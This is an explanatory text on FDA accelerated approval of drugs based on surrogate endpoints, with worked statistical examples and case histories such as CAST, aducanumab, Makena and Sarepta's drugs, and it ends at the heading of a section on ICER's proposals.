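National registries that record which implants surgeons later replace revealed the failure. Australia's registry had reported high replacement rates for DePuy's ASR hips by 2008. DePuy recalled them worldwide in August 2010, after British data showed that about one in eight patients with the ASR XL needed another operation within five years. By then surgeons had implanted about 93,000 ASR hips, including a related model never approved in the United States. In 2016 the FDA stopped accepting 510(k) submissions for metal-on-metal total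 hips and required manufacturers to submit full applications.

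## Approving a drug on a surrogate endpoint

A drug trial that waits for patients to die or have a stroke can take years. A company can often finish sooner by measuring something that changes earlier, such as the size of a tumour or the amount of virus in the blood. Since 1992 the FDA has granted accelerated approval to drugs whose effect on an early measurement probably predicts a benefit. Some HIV drugs reached patients this way before anyone had shown that they prolonged life. But an early measurement can be misleading. In the 1980s doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, and a trial later found that the drugs more than doubled the death rate.

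### How the HIV crisis led to the 1992 rule

Since 1962, US law has required companies to show that a drug is effective as well as safe. For a fatal disease, this could mean waiting until enough patients had died to reveal a difference between two groups. In October 1988, protesters organised by the activist group ACT UP demanded much faster access to promising AIDS drugs and an end to mandatory placebo groups. A week later, according to The Scientist's *Picking Up the Pace*, the FDA announced that it would consider approving drugs for life-threatening illnesses based on phase II results and could require more trials afterwards.

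The FDA had already approved the first HIV drug, AZT, in 1987. The National Academies describe this as approval on a surrogate endpoint, the number of CD4 cells (the immune cells that HIV destroys) in the blood. But the FDA also had strong direct evidence. In the main trial, 19 of the 137 patients on placebo had died, compared with one of the 145 on AZT.

The FDA had less evidence when it approved didanosine (ddI) in 1991 and zalcitabine (ddC) in 1992. Both drugs raised CD4 counts, but nobody yet knew whether they kept patients alive. Trials to test this were nearly complete, and both manufacturers had agreed to withdraw their drugs quickly if they failed. According to BioWorld, David Kessler, then head of the FDA, told reporters that the agency had taken a risk with ddI and had on balance been right to do so. He called the decision a model for accelerated approval, which the FDA proposed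 as a regulation in April 1992 and made final that December.

### What the rule requires

Under the FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations; Accelerated Approval* (1992), a drug qualifies if it treats a serious or life-threatening illness and offers a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. Helping patients who can't tolerate the existing treatments would count. The company must then:

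- show in well-controlled trials that the drug changes the surrogate endpoint
- give evidence that the surrogate is reasonably likely to predict a clinical benefit
- show that the likely benefit outweighs the risks
- run a confirmatory trial, which will usually be under way by the time of approval
- send its advertising to the FDA in advance.

If the confirmatory trial fails, or the company doesn't pursue it with enough effort, the FDA can withdraw the drug through a faster procedure than usual.

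The FDA conceded in 1992 that "reasonably likely" would always be a matter of judgment, and it still has no formula for deciding. *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Accelerated Approval* (Raver, Valentine and colleagues, 2025) describes what the agency now considers. Reviewers look at how well scientists understand the link between the disease and the surrogate, and how consistently the two go together in studies of patients. They also ask whether an earlier trial has shown the link, preferably with a similar drug, and how large or lasting a change in the surrogate has to be. The FDA considers the strongest evidence to be trials in which bigger changes in the surrogate went with bigger benefits. Showing that a drug has some biological effect is not enough. A drug is also a poor candidate if the confirmatory trial is not feasible.

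The FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* distinguishes three grades of surrogate:

| Grade | Evidence behind it | What it can support | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Still under study | No approval yet | Traces of tumour DNA in the blood |
| Reasonably likely | Strong biological or epidemiological reasons, but too little clinical data | Accelerated approval | CD4 count in 1992 |
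| Validated | A clear mechanism and strong clinical data | Traditional approval | Blood pressure, for preventing strokes |

A company that relies on a validated surrogate, such as blood pressure, doesn't have to confirm the benefit afterwards, because many earlier trials have shown that treatments that lower blood pressure also prevent strokes. Surrogates are therefore common outside accelerated approval too. The FDA based 45% of its new drug approvals between 2010 and 2012 on a surrogate.

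One commenter on the draft rule argued that it would let belief replace evidence. The FDA replied that companies would still have to prove the drug's effect on the surrogate to the usual standard. This is true, but such proof doesn't show whether the effect helps patients.

### The trial in which heart drugs raised deaths

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. During the 1980s many doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppress extra heartbeats, assuming that this would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the assumption.

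The researchers first gave each patient a drug and checked that it reduced the patient's extra heartbeats. They then randomly assigned the patients whose extra beats had largely disappeared to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo. In April 1989 they stopped giving patients two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients taking them were dying.

| After an average of 10 months | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
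|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from any cause | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |
| Deaths or cardiac arrests from irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |

The drugs caused roughly one extra death for every 21 patients who took them. They had already reduced extra heartbeats in every patient in the comparison, so a lack of effect on the surrogate does not explain the deaths. The drugs probably also triggered fatal heart rhythms, especially in damaged hearts, a danger that counting extra beats did not reveal.

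The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, which seemed safer. In its first two weeks of use, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it.

The FDA cited CAST in the 1992 rule as a reason for caution. The agency warned that a surrogate can mislead either because it doesn't cause the outcome or because the drug has a smaller benefit and greater harms than expected, which only a large, long trial would reveal.

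### Prentice's criteria

In 1989, the year CAST stopped the two drugs, the statistician Ross Prentice published the first influential definition of a valid surrogate. He wanted a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate to be equivalent to a test of whether it affects the outcome. People usually summarise his conditions as four criteria:

1. The treatment affects the surrogate.
2. The treatment affects the clinical outcome.
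3. The surrogate predicts the clinical outcome.
4. Among patients with the same surrogate result, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome.

If Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the clinical outcome, the fourth criterion is:

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

In words, once a doctor knows the surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient had adds nothing to the prediction.

An invented example shows why this criterion matters. Suppose two cancer drugs each shrink tumours in 60% of patients, compared with 20% on the standard treatment. Drug X has no other effects, but Drug Y is also toxic, which lowers every patient's chance of surviving two years by 15 percentage points.

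| Invented numbers | Standard treatment | Drug X | Drug Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients whose tumour shrinks | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Two-year survival if the tumour shrinks | 70% | 70% | 55% |
| Two-year survival if it doesn't | 40% | 40% | 25% |
| Two-year survival of the whole group | 46% | 58% | 43% |

In all three groups, survival is 30 percentage points higher among patients whose tumours shrink. Both drugs shrink far more tumours than the standard treatment, yet Drug X raises survival by 12 points and Drug Y lowers it by 3. A researcher who looked only at tumours would rate the two drugs equally. Drug Y fails the fourth criterion because, among patients with the same tumour result, fewer survive on Drug Y than on the standard treatment.

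A marker can also predict survival without affecting it. Patients whose tumours shrink may live longer only because they were healthier to begin with. In that case, a drug could shrink more tumours without extending anyone's life.

The fourth criterion is hard to satisfy. The Institute for Progress's *Proxy Praxis* (2025) calls the criteria too rigid, because one measurement rarely captures a treatment's whole effect. It is also hard to prove that a treatment has no effect beyond the one captured, since a small trial could easily miss it.

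Statisticians then tried to estimate what share of the treatment's effect the surrogate explains. They compare the effect before and after adjusting for the surrogate:

share explained = 1 − (effect after adjustment ÷ total effect)

For Drug X the share is 1 − (0 ÷ 12) = 1, or 100%. For Drug Y it is 1 − (−15 ÷ −3) = −4, or −400%, which makes no sense as a share. The measure fails when a drug helps in one way and harms in another, which is when regulators most need a warning.

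A deeper difficulty is that nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by assuming the worst case that fits the data. If the surrogate could plausibly improve while the treatment harms patients, its score falls towards zero.

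### Checking a surrogate across many trials

Most researchers now validate surrogates by comparing whole trials instead of individual patients. They collect randomised trials of similar treatments for the same disease. For each trial, they calculate how much the treatment changed the surrogate and how much it changed the clinical outcome. If treatments with larger effects on the surrogate consistently have larger effects on the outcome, the surrogate is useful for predicting how the next treatment will affect the outcome.

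Suppose researchers have six trials for each of two classes of cancer drug. All the numbers are invented.

| Trial | Extra patients whose tumour shrinks (percentage points) | Extra months of survival, class A | Extra months of survival, class B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 15 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 25 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 30 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

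The best-fitting straight line is the same for both classes:

extra months = 0.2 × (extra percentage points) − 1

The difference is how closely the trials follow the line. Researchers measure this with R², the share of the variation in survival effects that the surrogate effects account for. An R² of 1 would mean every trial lies exactly on the line.

R² = 1 − (squared distances from the line ÷ squared distances from the average)

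For class A, R² is 1 − (1 ÷ 18.5) = 0.95. For class B it is 1 − (9 ÷ 26.5) = 0.66.

Now a company tests a new drug and finds that it shrinks tumours in an extra 20% of patients. The line predicts three extra months of survival for either class. The 95% range around this prediction is:

prediction ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Here *n* is the number of trials, *x* is the new drug's effect on the surrogate, and *x̄* is the average effect in the earlier trials, 17.5 points. The sum at the end is 437.5, and *t* is a standard multiplier, 2.776 for six trials. The typical distance from the line, *s*, is 0.5 months for class A and 1.5 for class B. The range is 1.5 to 4.5 months for class A but −1.5 to 7.5 months for class B, so a new drug in class B could shorten patients' lives despite its good result on tumours.

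Repeating this calculation for different values of *x* gives the *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest effect on the surrogate at which the whole range is above zero. It is about 13 points for class A and about 31 for class B. None of the six trials achieved an effect as large as 31 points, so the surrogate is of little practical use for class B. The threshold is often more helpful than R² because it shows how large an effect a company's trial has to find.

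Real analyses also give more weight to larger trials and allow for the error in each trial's result. Even a good fit applies only to the disease and the kinds of treatment in the data. The Institute for Progress notes that progression-free survival, the time until a cancer grows or the patient dies, predicts overall survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer.

Multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, shows how much the two methods' results can differ. McIntyre (2024), in *Has the FDA lost the plot on surrogate endpoints?*, describes two analyses of minimal residual disease, a measure of the few cancer cells left after treatment. One covered eight studies with 4,907 patients and the other 20 studies with 12,926. In both, patients with less residual disease lived longer, but treatments with a larger effect on residual disease did not have a significantly larger effect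 on survival. The FDA's advisers still voted to accept the measure as a surrogate. They had some justification, since there were few trials and patients who relapse usually get other drugs, which can hide differences in survival.

The BELLINI trial is a reason to worry about surrogate endpoints. It tested adding another drug to a standard myeloma treatment in 291 patients. Those who received the extra drug had a 42% lower rate of progression or death, but a 19% higher overall death rate. In a trial of this size, the 19% difference could be due to chance, but the large effect on progression clearly did not carry over to survival.

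### HIV markers

The FDA took a risk when it approved the early HIV drugs ddI and ddC on the basis of CD4 counts, and later results largely supported the decision. The ACTG 175 trial then followed 2,467 patients. Those who took ddI, alone or with AZT, died at roughly half the rate of those who took AZT alone.

CD4 counts were still an imperfect guide. In the Concorde trial, 1,749 people with HIV but no symptoms took AZT either immediately or only once they became ill. Starting immediately raised CD4 counts but did not help people live longer. After three years, 92% of those who started immediately were alive, compared with 94% of those who waited.

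Researchers then found a better marker, viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood. In March 1996 the FDA granted accelerated approval to indinavir, one of a new class of drugs called protease inhibitors, because it lowered viral load and raised CD4 counts. The ACTG 320 trial compared two older drugs with the same two drugs plus indinavir in 1,156 patients, and stopped early in February 1997.

| | Two older drugs | Two older drugs plus indinavir |
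|---|---|---|
| Developed AIDS or died | 11% | 6% |
| Died | 3.1% | 1.4% |

The FDA now accepts viral load as a basis for traditional approval. Viral load probably works so well partly because HIV causes the disease, so a drug that suppresses the virus for long enough removes the source of the harm. An extra heartbeat, by contrast, may be only a sign of a damaged heart. The combinations of HIV drugs were also so effective that even a rough surrogate would have shown that they worked.

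### Aducanumab, from approval to discontinuation

People with Alzheimer's disease have clumps of a protein called amyloid in their brains. Biogen's drug aducanumab removes much of it. Biogen tested it in two trials of the same design with about 3,300 patients in total, and stopped both in March 2019 because early results suggested they would fail. A later analysis with more data gave conflicting results. In one trial, patients on the high dose declined 22% less than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In the other, they declined 2% more.

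In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisers whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence that aducanumab works. Ten said no and one was uncertain. In June 2021 the agency approved the drug anyway, through accelerated approval. It based the approval on the drug's removal of amyloid, which it had not asked the advisers to consider. Three of the advisers resigned.

The evidence for amyloid as a surrogate was weak at the time. The Institute for Progress says that several large trials had already shown that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow mental decline. At the National Academies workshop, the statistician Scott Emerson discussed an analysis of amyloid drugs in which researchers identified 34 trials but could get data from only 14, which showed no marked benefit. Emerson wanted the FDA to pool data across whole classes of drugs and look at the size of their effects, as the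 trial-level method does, and not only at whether the surrogate and the clinical outcome were correlated.

Scans also showed swelling or bleeding in the brains of about 40% of patients on the high dose of aducanumab, although many had no symptoms. Biogen first charged $56,000 a year and later halved the price. In 2022 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, restricted coverage largely to patients in clinical trials, and few people ever took the drug.

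The FDA had given Biogen until 2030 to report a confirmatory trial. On 31 January 2024, less than three years after the approval, Biogen announced it would stop selling aducanumab and end the trial. It said it wanted to use the money elsewhere and that the decision was unrelated to safety or effectiveness. The trial will therefore not show whether the drug helped patients.

Amyloid may still prove to be a usable surrogate. The FDA gave a similar drug, lecanemab, accelerated approval in January 2023 and full approval that July, after a trial found that it slowed decline by 27%. The difference was only 0.45 points on the same 18-point scale, and doctors disagree about whether patients would notice it. Lecanemab's later success doesn't show that the FDA had enough evidence to approve aducanumab in 2021, or that aducanumab works.

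### How much time surrogates save

Every figure for the time saved by using a surrogate is an estimate, because nobody can observe how long approval would have taken without one. One approach is to measure how much later the evidence of clinical benefit arrived, or was due to arrive.

| Drug | Surrogate | Rough time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Indinavir (HIV) | Viral load and CD4 count | 11 months, from approval to the ACTG 320 result |
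| Osimertinib (lung cancer) | Tumour shrinkage | 16 months, from accelerated to full approval |
| Resmetirom (liver disease) | Inflammation and scarring after 12 months | Up to 42 months, since the confirmatory study lasts 54 |

Emerson Chen and colleagues estimated in 2019 that using a surrogate instead of overall survival shortened cancer drug studies by about 11 months, roughly a tenth of the 8.3 years that Brown and colleagues found for the median drug.

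The estimate of time saved is larger when it is based on the wait for confirmation. Precision Medicine Online's *With New Authorities, FDA Continuing to Balance Access, Uncertainty in Accelerated Approval* cites an analysis of 93 accelerated approvals for cancer. Companies took a median of 3.1 years to verify the benefit if the confirmatory trial was already running at approval, and 5.5 years if it wasn't. The 5.5-year figure overstates the time saved because part of the delay came from starting the trial late.

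Surrogates also affect which drugs companies try to develop. Companies usually file patents soon after discovering a drug, so each year of trials leaves one year less to sell it without competition. The Institute for Progress describes a 2015 study by Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams that compared blood cancers with solid tumours. The FDA relied on surrogates in 92% of approvals for blood cancers and 53% for solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment. The researchers estimated that shortening the time to market by one year raises investment by 7% to 23%. The two groups of cancers differ in other ways, so surrogates probably don't explain the whole gap. They plausibly explain some of it, because without a surrogate companies have less reason to work on early-stage disease, where a survival trial could use up much of the patent's term.

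### The evidence behind the FDA's list

A 2016 law requires the FDA to publish a list of the surrogate endpoints it has used or would accept. Joseph Ross of Yale and his colleagues checked 37 of the markers on that list, all for chronic diseases other than cancer, and published the results in the medical journal JAMA in 2024. They looked for meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials, that tested whether treatment effects on the marker were associated with effects on patients' health.

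| Published evidence | Markers |
|---|---|
| No meta-analysis | 22 |
| At least one, but without consistently strong associations | 12 |
| At least one, with consistently strong associations | 3 |

Precision Medicine Online reports that the FDA considered most of the markers the team examined validated. FDA officials replied in a letter to the journal that the agency uses much more evidence than published meta-analyses, including internal meta-analyses. Ross answered that the agency should then publish that evidence.

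A marker without a published meta-analysis may still be good, and the study doesn't show that 34 of the 37 are misleading. But doctors and patients can't check an analysis the FDA doesn't publish, and companies developing other drugs can't learn from it.

New surrogates face a much harder test than old ones. The FDA's formal programme for qualifying surrogates for use by any company requires a trial-level analysis. In 2013, researchers began work on bone density as a surrogate for fractures in osteoporosis trials. They could use decades of existing data instead of running new trials, but the FDA didn't accept the measure until December 2025. According to the Institute for Progress, only four other surrogates were then going through the programme, while the FDA rarely re-examined the older markers on its list.

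### Patients who cannot wait

The strongest argument for accelerated approval is that some patients would die waiting for complete evidence. Gregory Meyer, who advises drug companies on regulation, told Precision Medicine Online that parents who know their child will die in their twenties are understandably willing to accept more risk. Ravi Parikh, a cancer doctor who has criticised how unevenly the FDA sets its follow-up requirements, said earlier access had improved many of his patients' lives.

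Critics mainly complain that the promised benefit often never appears. McIntyre cites a study in which 57% of cancer drugs with more than five years of follow-up after accelerated approval had not shown a clinical benefit. Some of these drugs may still work, since the lack of a result doesn't show that a drug failed. But patients have accepted side effects, and often large bills, without knowing how much the drugs helped them.

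Early approval can also make the missing evidence harder to collect. William Schultz, who helped to organise the National Academies workshop, described the concern that patients won't join a trial and risk getting a placebo if their doctor can already prescribe the drug. Future patients then have to choose a treatment without good evidence. McIntyre points out that when several companies rely on the same unvalidated surrogate, one failed confirmatory trial casts doubt on all their drugs, because it may be unclear whether the drug or the surrogate was at fault.

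In 1992 the FDA expected to accept a surrogate endpoint only when the disease was especially severe, the surrogate had strong support, or both. By that standard, a drug for advanced AIDS should need less evidence than a drug for a slow disease with several good treatments. The right standard for a single disease can also change over time. When myeloma killed most patients within a few years, an uncertain drug was often worth trying. In a trial published in 2023, about 90% of newly diagnosed patients were alive after four years, so such patients can now wait longer for proof and have more to lose from a toxic drug.

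## Confirming the benefit after approval, and withdrawing drugs that fail

A company that wins accelerated approval can sell its drug before anyone knows whether it helps patients, on condition that it then finds out. Some drugs have been shown to help within a couple of years, but others have stayed on sale for a decade or more without an answer. Makena, a drug intended to prevent premature births, stayed on sale for four years after a large trial found that it didn't work. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA more power over late trials and failed drugs. The agency now removes failed drugs faster, but it still leaves some on the market with very little evidence that they help patients.

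### What happens after an accelerated approval

The company agrees with the FDA on a confirmatory trial and a date for finishing it. Ideally, researchers assign patients at random to the new drug or an existing treatment and compare an outcome that matters to patients, such as how long they live. If the new drug does better, the FDA converts the accelerated approval to a regular one. If the drug fails, the FDA usually asks the company to withdraw it and can force the company to do so.

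The FDA approves a drug for specific uses, called indications, and can withdraw one while leaving the others approved. A drug that fails in bladder cancer may stay on sale for breast cancer. Most studies of accelerated approval therefore count indications instead of drugs.

Some confirmatory trials don't settle whether a drug works. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026), a report for the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), describes the case of Ocaliva, a drug for a chronic liver disease. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in 2016. By 2024 the confirmatory data showed no reduction in deaths or liver transplants, although patients on the drug did better than untreated patients whose records came from outside the trial. The FDA refused to grant full approval but left the drug on sale while it considered more data.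 In 2025 the FDA found further safety problems, and the manufacturer withdrew Ocaliva at its request.

### How many cancer drugs confirmed a benefit

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) covers 46 cancer indications that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2017, each with more than five years of follow-up.

| Result of confirmatory trials | Indications | Share |
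|---|---|---|
| Patients lived longer or had a better quality of life | 20 | 43% |
| No gain in either | 19 | 41% |
| No result yet | 7 | 15% |

Some news coverage made this sound worse than it was. TRT World's headline, *Most fast-track cancer drugs lack life benefits*, is right about "most" only if the seven unfinished trials count as failures, which gives 26 of 46, or the 57% that McIntyre cites. Among the 39 indications with a result, there were 20 successes and 19 failures.

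Both groups probably include some misclassified drugs. AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) notes that larger or longer trials might have found benefits that the existing trials missed, and that a statistically significant gain can still be too small for a patient to notice.

The results were at least better than those for earlier drugs. Healio's *‘Substantial uncertainty’ about clinical value of most accelerated approval cancer drugs* (2024) mentions a previous analysis in which only 14% of indications approved between 2008 and 2012 led to longer survival. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the newer study also counted improvements in quality of life.

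The FDA converted 29 of the 46 indications to regular approval and 10 ended in withdrawal. The other seven were still open after a median of 6.3 years. Since only 20 had shown a gain in survival or quality of life, at least nine won regular approval without one. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff also looked at the evidence behind all 48 conversions among cancer indications approved from 2013 to 2023:

| Basis for regular approval | Conversions |
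|---|---|
| Longer overall survival | 19 |
| Longer time before the cancer grew or the patient died | 21 |
| Tumour shrinkage and how long it lasted | 5 |
| Tumour shrinkage alone | 2 |
| None: the confirmatory trial was negative | 1 |

So in 28 of the 48 cases, the company confirmed a surrogate with another surrogate or with more data on the same one. The FDA accepts this for some cancers, which helps to explain why its own staff have reported better results. According to Citeline's *Accelerated Approval*, a 25-year review by FDA staff found that more than half of cancer drugs with accelerated approval had a confirmed benefit.

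Accepting a second surrogate can be reasonable if that surrogate predicts survival well. But Edward Cliff, the study's senior author, told AACR that the FDA "relinquishes significant leverage" when it converts an approval, because it then has more trouble getting further trials finished or withdrawing the drug. The company also has little reason to run another trial, since the result might be negative.

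In 30 of the 48 conversions, the regular approval covered a different group of patients from the accelerated one. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* reports that the most common change, in 38% of conversions, was to patients who had tried fewer other treatments. These patients are often easier to recruit, and a drug that helps them may reach many more people. However, a trial in these patients may not show whether the drug helped those covered by the accelerated approval, especially if the result is negative.

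Companies and the FDA seem to be withdrawing failed cancer drugs sooner. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff found that the time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6, while the time to regular approval rose from 1.6 years to 3.6. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite another analysis in which withdrawals also became faster, but the average time to regular approval fell from 4.3 years for 1992–2013 to 2.3 years for 2014–2024.

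These trends are less certain than they look because the recent figures are missing the slowest cases. A drug approved in 2017, for example, could not have taken 9.9 years to fail by the time of the 2024 study. The number of withdrawals is better evidence of a change. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count six cancer indications withdrawn between 1999 and 2021, and 25 since.

### Other diseases and other routes

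Drugs for other diseases have a similar record, according to AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate End Points in FDA Accelerated Approvals* (2025), which describes a July 2025 JAMA study. The researchers found 50 non-cancer products, including 12 vaccines, that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2024.

| Status | Products |
|---|---|
| Regular approval, based on a clinical outcome | 9 |
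| Regular approval, based on a surrogate | 10 |
| Withdrawn | 3 |
| Still under accelerated approval | 28 |

Seven of the 19 conversions used the same endpoint as the original approval. The 28 unconverted products are not necessarily late, because they had been on the market for a median of 3.7 years, while companies had planned to submit their confirmatory results a median of 4.6 years after approval. Lead author Ian Liu argues in a news report on the findings, Craven's *Study* (2025), that nearly all confirmatory trials should mainly measure clinical benefit, because otherwise patients can't be sure the drug is helping them.

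Many cancer drugs are approved with no requirement to confirm their benefit. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports on a July 2026 JAMA study, which found that most adult cancer drug approvals over the past two decades were regular approvals that expanded a drug's use based on a surrogate endpoint. Unlike accelerated approval, regular approval doesn't require a confirmatory trial. Studies of accelerated approval therefore miss much of the uncertainty about cancer drugs, and stricter rules for that route alone could encourage companies to seek regular approval based on a surrogate instead.

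### Why confirmatory trials run late

A drug with accelerated approval earns money whether or not it works, and a failed confirmatory trial could end its sales, so its manufacturer has an incentive to delay the trial. In 2022 a federal inspector general found that, of 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials, 35 had trials past their original completion dates. Medicare and Medicaid, two public insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion on drugs with late trials between 2018 and 2021. Manufacturers told Kaltenboeck and colleagues that they recognised the incentive to delay but thought the vast majority of companies acted in good faith.

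Small companies may also lack the money for a trial until they can sell the drug. Stealth BioTherapeutics planned to pay for its confirmatory trials of Forzinity, a drug for the genetic disorder Barth syndrome, by selling a voucher for faster FDA review that it would receive on approval. The company also has few patients to recruit, since fewer than 150 people in the United States have the disease.

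Even for more common diseases, recruiting patients gets harder once doctors can prescribe the drug outside the trial. Some patients in the comparison group also switch to the new drug when their disease gets worse, which makes any difference in survival harder to detect.

Folotyn, a drug for a rare lymphoma, shows how long confirmation can take. The FDA approved it in 2009, before the confirmatory trials had started. Doctors then began to use it as a standard treatment, so fewer patients were available for a trial. The company had also failed to settle what dose to test in combination with other drugs, and in 2019 another manufacturer took over Folotyn. The FDA and the new owner have agreed on a trial that should finish in 2030, 21 years after approval.

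A company can avoid much of this by using one trial for both decisions. It recruits the patients before approval and applies based on an early measurement, such as tumour shrinkage. It then follows the same patients to see whether they live longer. The FDA's guidance on cancer drugs describes how to design one. Such a trial takes longer to set up than a small study without a comparison group, but the company doesn't have to recruit a second set of patients after the drug goes on sale.

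In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, Tibau, Hwang and colleagues studied 102 cancer indications that the FDA approved between 1992 and 2022 and later converted to full approval. They looked for features associated with faster confirmation.

| Feature at accelerated approval | Median years to regular approval, with the feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory trial under way | 2.8 | 5.6 |
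| Priority review | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| Boxed warning, the FDA's most serious safety label | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Low benefit in the first trial | 3.8 | 2.4 |

The difference associated with starting the trial early remained when Tibau and colleagues added withdrawn drugs to their analysis. Timing probably doesn't explain all of it, because a company that expects its drug to succeed has more reason to start early. The analysis also considered each feature separately, so it can't show how much each one contributed.

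Indications whose confirmatory trials showed longer survival also won regular approval sooner, after a median of 2.2 years compared with 3.7 years for the rest. Tibau and colleagues conclude that doctors and patients should treat a long delay as a warning about the drug. A regulator could likewise review an approval more closely when its confirmatory trial falls behind.

### How Makena stayed on the market

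Makena was a synthetic hormone that doctors injected every week into pregnant women who had already had a premature baby. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in February 2011 based on a trial of 463 women. Of those on the drug, 37% gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo. Early birth was the surrogate for the benefit still to be confirmed, which was fewer babies dying or becoming seriously ill.

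The 55% rate on placebo was well above what the researchers had expected, so the drug may have looked effective partly because the comparison group did unusually badly.

The confirmatory trial, PROLONG, had started in 2009, before approval. But US doctors were soon prescribing Makena routinely, and few women wanted to risk getting a placebo, so the researchers had to recruit most participants abroad, largely in Russia and Ukraine. The trial of about 1,700 women took until 2018 to complete.

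In results released in March 2019, Makena failed on both the surrogate and the clinical outcome. About 11% of women on the drug gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on placebo. Between 5% and 6% of babies in each group died or had a serious complication.

That October, the FDA's advisers voted by only 9 to 7 to withdraw Makena. FDA staff took another year to propose withdrawal. The manufacturer contested the proposal, arguing that the women in PROLONG had been at lower risk than those in the first trial, and that the drug might still help high-risk women in the United States. The women in the two trials did differ, since about 31% of those on placebo in the first trial gave birth before 35 weeks, almost three times the rate in PROLONG. But nobody had identified a group of women in PROLONG for whom Makena clearly worked, and the company was asking to keep selling the drug while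 it looked for one.

At a hearing in October 2022, the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 in favour of withdrawing Makena's approval. The FDA withdrew it on 6 April 2023. By then the drug had been on the market for 12 years, four of them after the failed trial.

### The powers Congress added in 2022

In December 2022, while the Makena case was still open, Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. It made four main changes to accelerated approval:

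- The FDA can require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug.
- Companies must report on the trial every 180 days instead of once a year.
- The FDA can use a faster procedure to withdraw an approval. It must explain its reasons and let the company appeal and the public comment.
- A new council within the FDA oversees accelerated approval and reports every year.

Under the FDA's later guidance, a trial counts as "under way" only if the company has started enrolling patients, is making progress and has a realistic completion date. Tibau and colleagues suggest that the FDA could go further and sometimes require companies to finish recruiting before approval. Makena's history supports this suggestion. PROLONG would probably have counted as under way in 2011, but it took seven more years, largely because recruitment was slow.

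Companies have contested a proposed withdrawal only three times:

| Drug | FDA proposed withdrawal | Withdrawal complete | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avastin, for breast cancer | December 2010 | November 2011 | 11 months |
| Makena, for premature birth | October 2020 | April 2023 | 30 months |
| Pepaxto, for multiple myeloma | July 2023 | February 2024 | 7 months |

Only the Pepaxto case used the new procedure. Seven months is a clear improvement on 30, but it leaves out the wait before the FDA moved to withdraw the drug. In July 2021 the agency had warned doctors that patients given Pepaxto in its confirmatory trial seemed to be dying sooner than those on the comparison treatment. The manufacturer agreed to withdraw the drug that October, then changed its mind. The process took about two and a half years from the warning.

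Most companies withdraw when the FDA asks. Gilead, for example, withdrew its drug Trodelvy as a treatment for bladder cancer after a trial showed no gain in survival. The prospect of a faster formal procedure may make companies more willing to agree, but the FDA had begun reviewing old approvals before Congress passed the Act, so it can't be the reason for all 25 recent cancer withdrawals.

The FDA has been less consistent with drugs for rare diseases. In September 2025 it granted Forzinity accelerated approval, although the drug's maker, Stealth, did not have to start enrolling patients in its confirmatory trial until early 2026. An exception is easier to defend for a disease with so few patients, but the problems with Folotyn also began with approval before enrolment.

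The FDA's treatment of Sarepta's drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy is harder to defend. Exondys 51 is supposed to restore dystrophin, a muscle protein that these patients lack. Key FDA staff thought that patients would need at least 10% of the normal level, but the drug produced less than 1%. The FDA still approved it in 2016. In April 2026 Sarepta was still selling it and still owed the confirmatory results. Trial results released in November 2025 showed no statistically significant difference in stair climbing after 96 weeks between patients on two similar Sarepta drugs and patients on placebo. The company plans to seek regular approval for both anyway.

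The FDA first did too little about Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy, and then acted too abruptly. In the confirmatory trial, treated children gained 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement and those on placebo gained 1.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. The FDA still converted the drug's accelerated approval to full approval for children who could walk, citing secondary measures such as how quickly they could stand up, and granted accelerated approval for those who couldn't. After the deaths that also led the FDA to revoke Sarepta's platform designation, the agency demanded that the company stop shipping the drug. It did not use the formal withdrawal procedure, which would have given patients and doctors a chance to respond before they lost access. Families protested, and the agency soon allowed treatment again for children who could walk.

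### ICER's proposals and the industry's reply

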